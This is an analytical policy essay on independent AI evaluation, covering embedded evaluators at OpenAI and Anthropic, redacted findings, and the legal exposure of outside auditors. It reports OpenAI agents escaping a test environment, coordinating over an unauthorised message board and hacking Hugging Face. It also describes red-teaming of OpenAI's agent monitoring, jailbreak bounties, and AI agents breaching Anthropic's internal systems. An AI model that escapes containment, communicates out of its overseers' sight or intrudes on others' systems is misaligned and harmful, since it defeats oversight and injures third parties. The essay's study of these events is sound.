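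The two companies differ most in the scope of access they give evaluators. OpenAI gives its evaluators some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and they may well do so, since those commitments were weaker than Altman's promise.

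METR's work at OpenAI has a limited scope. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records, so it could find a failure that OpenAI's own tests had missed. It would probably not see a worse failure in a smaller run.

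Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire might receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

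Apollo has agreed not to publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring misses a tenth of what its internal agents do. If Apollo can verify this from the monitoring records, it can publish the figure. If it can't, and OpenAI refuses to confirm the figure, it can report only that OpenAI refused and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

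The rule prevents a careless remark from becoming a published finding, and formal confirmation makes OpenAI answerable for the statement. But people are most useful to an investigator when they know something the records don't show, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether the public learns it.

Apollo can always describe the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can also explain how a redaction affects a reader's ability to judge its conclusions. This stops a company from quietly removing the caveats from a finding, though it doesn't restore the missing evidence.

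Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot includes four such claims: training did not encourage models to subvert control, strong tests do not provoke them to do so, they have not tried it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Because each claim could turn out to be false, the assessment is more useful than a general review of safety. Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

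Common standards could spare each evaluator from negotiating such terms alone. The September letter cites AEF-1, a standard for evaluation terms, and links to work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as examples of early adoption. But a standard that evaluators adopt doesn't bind the company until the company signs a contract on those terms. The cited METR work dates from May 2026. In October, METR published another review under terms that let Anthropic veto it, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's demand for full editorial control.

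### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest test so far of embedding evaluators in a company is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also provided measurements from training and forecasts for a future model.

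METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes are additive, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

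Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one score, and METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

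Outsiders could not have made the same estimate, because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. METR learned these models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using them, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks that explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

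Access to staff helped METR interpret claims about productivity. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may still fail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

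Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

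Readers therefore know the conclusion and roughly what kind of evidence is behind it, but can't check whether that evidence supports it. The redacted material doesn't seem to have made the estimate much more precise. The range METR considered unsurprising after seeing everything, 1.3 to 3, is nearly as wide as the 1.1 to 2.9 it got from the benchmark scores alone. The two ranges measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team did not agree unanimously.

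Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the information had commercial value and could help competitors speed up their research. This is a plausible safety reason, particularly for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But a company protecting its lead over competitors would want the same redactions, and a reader can't separate the two motives.

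The September letter might not have prevented these redactions, because it allows companies to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and a method for training models faster would probably qualify. To prevent them, the letter would need a narrower exception, or someone other than the company to decide which secrets qualify.

### The public and private risk reports

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied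 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public statement was true, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But someone who read only that statement could have placed Anthropic anywhere from, say, 1.3 to 1.9, and would not have learned that the company thought it might already have passed two.

That number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company will meet the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks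 Anthropic has already crossed it.

METR's figure of two does not settle the question because it compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for part of the period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review of the August report, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. An outside tester would have had little chance of reaching that judgement, because it depends on how Anthropic's research was progressing and how the company interpreted its own policy.

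Readers learned about the private estimate on 5 November, a week after METR finished its work and about three months after the public report. METR published quickly, so most of the delay came from the time an outsider needed to get access, read the documents and check the figures. If AI keeps shortening the time between models, an assessment that takes this long could be out of date by the time it is published.

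### Six days at OpenAI

The other investigation followed an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the original report. Its authors are Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked as a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the breach, and list its conditions:

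- The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices.
- They could examine only seven questions, which they had agreed with OpenAI beforehand.
- They could not send queries to the main model involved.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

Each condition limits a different part of the work. Investigators often discover the most important question only after reading the records, and a fixed list makes that question harder to pursue. The investigation, fairly described as "brief" in the report's title, had three people for six days, or 18 person-days of work, compared with nearly 140 for METR's study of Anthropic.

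The ban on queries limited what the investigators could learn about causes. They could study records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. With access to the model, they could also have recreated the situation and changed one detail at a time, such as removing the message board or telling the agents plainly that the target was a real company, to see whether the hack still happened. Without such tests, it is hard to tell how likely the model is to do something similar again.

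OpenAI may have had a good reason for the ban. A model that has just escaped from a test and attacked another company is dangerous to run, and setting up a safe environment takes time. If so, evaluators should get a second, longer visit once the environment is ready, since otherwise only OpenAI can run the experiments.

The investigators also needed AI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's API, or about $22,000 per investigator per day. They warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation. If OpenAI's models tend to overlook or excuse certain behaviour, a model from the same family may do so when it summarises the records. Investigators can reduce this risk by checking samples by hand or using another company's model, although the latter means sending OpenAI's confidential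 records to a competitor.

A separate exercise gave METR and Redwood Research more freedom to attack a system. They spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the software that monitors the company's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. The evaluators would need to return to show that the new version works, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again.

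### Dependence, social ties and revocable access

An embedded evaluator can lose access by annoying the company. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through METR's assessment at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But readers who wanted to know whether Anthropic devotes enough computing power to safety did not get an answer, and METR could only report that the check had ended.

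AI companies have less financial leverage over METR than over most auditors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it free use of their models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The $400,000 bill at OpenAI shows how valuable such credits can be. A group without them might have to raise that sum before it could investigate.

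A common fund, like the one in the environmental auditor trial, would reduce this dependence. If every large AI company paid into it, the fund could cover computing costs as well as salaries, and no single company could cut off an evaluator whose findings it disliked. The September letter asks for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report, but doesn't say who should provide it.

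Social ties between evaluators and the company are hard to remove. AI companies often want to hire the people qualified to assess their research. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure deals reasonably well with a known offer, but not with an evaluator who hopes for one or who has come to like the company's staff after working beside them for eleven weeks.

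Employees also take a risk when they talk to evaluators. OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR, and the dismissals are disputed. Whatever the facts, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an outsider. The September letter asks companies to allow "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". For that to work, employees need to know in advance what they are free to say and that the company won't punish them for saying it.

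METR's record suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected that the survey was small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

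Anthropic planned to revise the report, and by August it had given METR far more access and was gradually giving up control over what METR published. Anthropic could edit the text about Mythos 5.1 that METR published on 1 September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, although Anthropic did neither. For the November assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact. Anthropic seems to have become more willing to let METR state its opinion as METR's evidence became more sensitive.

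This is the strongest evidence for METR's independence, but it comes from one company that chose to be generous. METR's criticism in May was also relatively easy for Anthropic to accept, because METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that it should stop training a model.

Defenders of embedding can argue that without it, outsiders would realistically know less. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements can at least read the unpublished material and report their conclusions. Employee-like access already creates security risks, such as stolen credentials, and giving hundreds of researchers the same access would multiply them. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions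 in the November assessment but accepts them if they were necessary to get it. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a large group of outside auditors who are more independent but see much less. There are very few embedded evaluators at present. METR took part in both investigations described here and has agreements with both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about each of them.

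A second embedded team could check METR's redacted evidence without making it public. If two organisations with separate funding read the same confidential data and reached the same figure, readers would have more reason to believe it. The September letter asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI has admitted four but given them different tasks, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR, so neither arrangement yet provides this check.

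## What legal protection do outside auditors need?

Embedded evaluators have a contract with the company, so they know roughly what they are allowed to do. Most other outside auditors have no such contract. In the United States, an auditor who opens accounts under invented names, uses software to copy web pages or tries to make a chatbot break its rules may face several kinds of legal claims. The company can also close the auditor's account without going to court.

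### Six separate risks

Suppose the hiring auditor tests the company's public website instead of its API. The auditor invents 400 applicants, opens an account for each, and writes a program that submits their CVs and saves the replies. If the company's terms forbid false identities and automated access, the auditor has probably broken a contract. Breaking into real applicants' files would be a different and more serious matter, and publishing those applicants' CVs would raise further problems.

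| Risk | What triggers it | Who can act | Main protection in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-access law | Entering an account, file or system that is off limits | Prosecutors or the company | Court rulings that have narrowed the law |
| Breach of contract | Fake accounts, scraping or forbidden tests | The company | Limits on the damages it can claim |
| Ban on circumvention | Bypassing a technical lock on copyrighted material | The company or copyright owner, and sometimes prosecutors | An exemption for security research |
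| Copyright | Copying or publishing protected posts, pictures or text | The copyright owner | Fair use, which courts judge case by case |
| Privacy law | Collecting data about identifiable people | Regulators, and sometimes those people | Collecting little, and deleting or anonymising it |
| Account suspension | Anything the company considers a breach of its terms | The company alone | An appeal, if the company offers one |

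A single audit can expose an auditor to several of these risks, and protection against one may not help with another. For example, a prosecutor's promise not to bring charges does not stop a company from suing.

### When is an audit a computer crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000. For years, prosecutors and companies could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms of service lacked authorisation.

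Christian Sandvig, whose team had proposed the sock-puppet audit, and other researchers challenged that interpretation in court in 2016. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to post fictitious job listings and job-seeker profiles on hiring websites to look for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The judge then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects this kind of research. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

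The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money, although he was allowed to use it only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded authorised access despite his improper purpose, because people do so only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

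This helps sock-puppet auditors, who see only what the platform shows any user. But the court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. Auditors are also less safe once a company has told them to stay away. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which kept collecting Facebook users' data after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked it.

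None of these cases settled whether an auditor violates the CFAA by jailbreaking a language model, which means using a prompt designed to get around its safety training. An auditor with a paid account may obtain instructions that the model should have refused to give. This looks more like *Van Buren* than like breaking in, because the auditor hasn't opened anyone else's files. Still, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a developer could sue under the CFAA over access it didn't intend to give. They note that OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright lawsuit.

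In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must test a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve safety. An audit for racial bias doesn't clearly fit that definition. But the department also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself justify federal charges. That statement covers many classic sock-puppet audits.

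Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still counted the department's safeguards among the protections that security researchers had and AI safety researchers lacked. The policy is an instruction to prosecutors, so a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. It also doesn't bind the states. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website and warned the state before publishing. Four months later, a county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

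### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

A company that can't win under the CFAA may still win a claim for breach of contract. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that the analytics firm hiQ probably did not violate the CFAA by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the firm accepted a $500,000 judgment.

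X made both kinds of claim when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, Nayar explains in a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported CCDH in court. X complained that CCDH had scraped its site and had used another organisation's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. X wanted compensation for losing advertisers who left after reading CCDH's reports.

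A federal judge in California dismissed X's case against CCDH on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The judge concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. The contract claim failed largely because X's losses came from what CCDH had published, not from the scraping. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm the law covers, such as damaged files.

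That reasoning protects auditors against the largest claims, since a critical report can cost a company far more than the data collection behind it. The groups supporting CCDH made a similar argument, objecting to companies using contract claims to recover damages for harm to their reputation, according to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. But the reasoning doesn't give auditors a right to scrape, and a company that sued only for the cost of the extra traffic, or for an order to stop, might do better.

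X appealed. At a hearing in autumn 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Judges' questions are only a rough guide to how they will rule. A decision in CCDH's favour would bind federal courts in the western states, including California, where many of these companies are based.

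A lawsuit can be expensive even for a defendant who wins. X has also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts. In December 2025 an appeals court let X continue its cases against the group in Ireland and Singapore, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to try to stop them. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on its defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Most university research groups could not afford that, so the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop them from doing audits.

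### Technical locks, copyright and privacy

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted material, even if they don't intend to copy it unlawfully. Companies can sue over this, and deliberate violations for commercial gain can be crimes. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One covers good-faith security research.

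Researchers petitioned for a similar exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not solve them. That is a reasonable reading, but the decision left these researchers without the protection that security researchers have. It also didn't settle when, if ever, a jailbreak counts as bypassing a technical lock.

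Researchers could try again in the next round, for which petitions were due on 24 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about the law on reporting security flaws. Even if a petition succeeded, the exemption would let people bypass a lock but not distribute tools for doing so, which could make it harder for a second team to repeat an audit.

Copyright law matters most to auditors who test for copying. The artist Reid Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film stills, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account. In its terms, the company warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". A test for copying has to produce infringing images on purpose, so a company could also use a clause aimed at pirates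 against an auditor. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model went further, ending a user's access if they used the model's output in certain intellectual property lawsuits.

Privacy law protects the people whose data an audit uses, who may never learn of the audit, so the company can't waive that protection for them. Facebook cited these people's privacy when it shut down the Ad Observatory. An auditor can lower the privacy risk by storing only the data the test needs. Invented applicants are a good choice for the hiring audit because, unlike real CVs, they don't expose anyone's personal data.

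### Suspension without a court

Closing the auditor's account is the quickest way for a company to end an audit, and usually the cheapest. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether each suspension was justified.

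Researchers who lose an account may also lose access to the model for all their other work. Midjourney suspended Southen's accounts without refunds, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and blocked the email addresses and credit cards he would have needed to open new ones. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers avoid this risk by choosing milder tests, such as studying text when pictures would be more revealing. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred and may understate the problem.

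### The two safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer both a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue researchers, and a technical one, which is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. Auditors need both because a company that never sues them can still suspend their accounts.

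| Proposed promise | What it would do for an auditor |
|---|---|
| Treat the research as authorised under the CFAA | Remove the basis for most claims of unauthorised access |
| Make no claim under section 1201 | Allow tests that bypass a technical lock |
| Waive terms that forbid the research | Remove the contract claim |
| Confirm the auditor's good faith if someone else sues | Help the defence, though it can't stop the case |
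| Allow research that goes against the company's interests | Protect audits likely to embarrass the company |
| Give applications for access an independent and prompt review | Reduce favouritism |
| Hear appeals and restore wrongly suspended accounts | Let the audit continue |

The first promise is stronger than a promise not to sue. Liability under the CFAA depends on whether access was authorised, so a company that authorises the research in advance also makes a prosecution much harder. If it only promises not to sue, prosecutors can still argue that the access was unlawful. However, no company can fully protect auditors from criminal law. An auditor who gets an image generator to produce sexual pictures of children may commit a crime whatever the developer has agreed to. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors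 for such tests.

In return, auditors would test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

### What companies have adopted

For their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection. Some had safe harbors for security research, but these usually covered problems such as unauthorised account access, not biased or dangerous model answers. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

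After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting the idea. In 2023, leading developers had promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In February 2025, Stanford HAI called their progress uneven and repeated the finding that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

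A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In its bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy's rules. This protection is broad for the people it covers, but the programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers can report those to a separate email address, and the policy's legal protection doesn't cover that work. The policy also contains no promise about account suspensions.

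HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws for many companies, lists an earlier Anthropic programme as having the Gold Standard Safe Harbor label. Anthropic (2026) has since closed that programme. The label refers to a standard text that treats good-faith research as authorised. HackerOne's record of the May 2026 policy has fields for this label and for a newer AI safe harbor, and both are blank. They may be blank only because nobody filled them in, but the policy's text contains no statement that the research is authorised.

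Companies have also opened separate programmes for particular kinds of test. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", which reliably defeats a model's defences across many topics. The company wanted jailbreaks that could help people misuse an unreleased system for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes. Such programmes permit tests that would otherwise get an account banned, but only on subjects the company chooses. An auditor testing the same model for racial bias would not be covered.

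Other programmes give selected users access to a company's most capable cybersecurity models. *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that the private vetting lists for two of them, Daybreak Blue and Fairwind, shut out independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. Vetting is sensible for models that can break into computers, but it means that only people the company has already approved have permission to test them.

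### Who decides what counts as good faith?

Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith. In 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved that right. Anthropic's May 2026 policy still does, although it says the company will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the rules. A researcher who finds a minor flaw can probably rely on that promise, but it is least dependable when a finding is very embarrassing to the company and the auditor most needs protection.

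The policy also asks researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic has confirmed in writing that they may. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no deadline for giving permission. If Anthropic never answered, a researcher would have to choose between staying silent and risking the loss of the safe harbor. A 90-day limit would protect users while the company repaired the flaw, and would let the researcher publish even if the company did nothing.

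Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The old rules would then still cover vulnerabilities that researchers had already disclosed, but not those they were still investigating. An auditor planning a six-month study would need the original promise to last for the whole study.

### Registration and anonymity

Under the same policy, researchers must create their accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to every request they send. This helps Anthropic distinguish them from criminals. Being identifiable does little to hinder a search for security flaws, because a login page has the same flaws no matter who tests it.

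In a fairness audit, however, labelling all 400 applications would let the company single them out, as it can on an audit API. The safe harbor would protect the auditor from a lawsuit but make a favourable result almost worthless as evidence.

Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, non-profits or public bodies decide who gets access. Each organisation would approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse of its API keys. The company would then no longer choose its auditors, provided it didn't exclude organisations critical of it from the list of partners. The paper compares the result to a "researcher API". However, the company could still recognise every request made with these keys, so it could detect the audit.

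One solution would be to register the audit with someone other than the company. Before starting, the hiring auditor could give a university a sealed list of accounts, the test plan and the dates. The accounts would look like any others. If the company suspended an account or threatened to sue, the university would confirm that the audit had been registered in advance, and the company would have to restore any suspended account.

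The company would then know about that account, so the auditor should treat any answers it receives later with suspicion. The answers collected before the suspension would still be good evidence, and the auditor could keep using the accounts the company hadn't found. For this to work, the company would have to agree in advance to accept the university's word and to waive its ban on false identities for registered audits.

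### Would safe harbors protect attackers?

Criminals could claim to be researchers. Both may ask a model to write malware, and a company may be unable to tell the two apart until the harm is done.

Longpre and colleagues suggest a good way to protect outside auditors from lawsuits, drawing on an earlier proposal for social media research. Protection would depend on people's conduct rather than what they call themselves. Anyone who claimed it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules on privacy, harm and disclosure. A thief who sold stolen data would fail that test and could still be sued or prosecuted.

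Protecting researchers from account suspensions is harder, because a later review can't take back dangerous instructions that a user already has. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts a month over requests for malware, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If it had to spare everyone who claimed to be a researcher, many of the other 9,900 would make the same claim. Suspending accounts first and hearing appeals later would give attackers almost nothing, but it would delay the researchers. If an appeal took six weeks, the company could replace the version of the model they were testing before the appeal was decided.

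Independent review before the test would spare those 100 researchers the delay, and it makes most sense for the most dangerous subjects. An auditor studying biological weapons should expect checks that would be excessive for one comparing how a model responds to different CVs. Disclosure rules can also limit what attackers learn from published work, for example by letting an auditor report how often a jailbreak succeeds without printing the prompt. Ninety days may be too short for some flaws, since a jailbreak can be harder to fix than a software bug and may work on other companies' models.

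### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, a dispute arose over whether security research had stayed within the rules. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme. In under 12 hours, the agents found a way into internal business systems through software Anthropic had bought from other companies. Chowdhary reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

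Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

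The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Anthropic had accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

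Under the May 2026 rules, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists, and they should avoid deliberately reading communications or other stored data. Opening Slack messages and salary records is hard to reconcile with those limits. But a researcher who stopped at the first login could show only that access was possible, not what data was exposed, and the company might dismiss the report as trivial. How much proof is enough depends on details that outsiders don't have, such as how many files the agents opened.

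Anthropic can promise not to sue over access to its own systems, but it can't make that promise for its software suppliers. A supplier could still sue if the agents entered its computers.

Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, so it benefits from publicity about a break-in at a famous company, while Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the break-in down. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed it better. His judgment supports the value of the finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

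Under the May policy, Anthropic would decide that question, and its decision would determine whether Cathedral keeps its protection from legal action. An independent reviewer could compare the agents' logs with Anthropic's records and reach a decision that neither side controlled.

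## Can law take access out of the company's hands?

A safe harbor helps auditors who already have access to a system. A law can go further and order the company to give auditors access. The European Union has done this for the largest online platforms and has given officials similar powers over AI models. American law mostly requires AI companies to describe their testing, and leaves them to negotiate access with their evaluators.

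### Three routes under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Three provisions give outsiders a way to examine the platforms:

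- **Vetted access, Article 40(4).** A national regulator approves researchers and orders the platform to give them data, including data the public can't see.
- **Public data, Article 40(12).** The platform must give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. Researchers apply to the platform, not to a regulator.
- **Yearly audits, Article 37.** The platform hires and pays an audit firm to check whether it complies with the Act.

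The regulator chooses who gets vetted access, while the platform screens applicants for public data and picks its own auditor. In all three cases, the platform supplies much of the evidence.

Article 40 covers a study only if the researcher can connect it to a "systemic risk", a broad category that includes illegal content and harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

### One application to study TikTok

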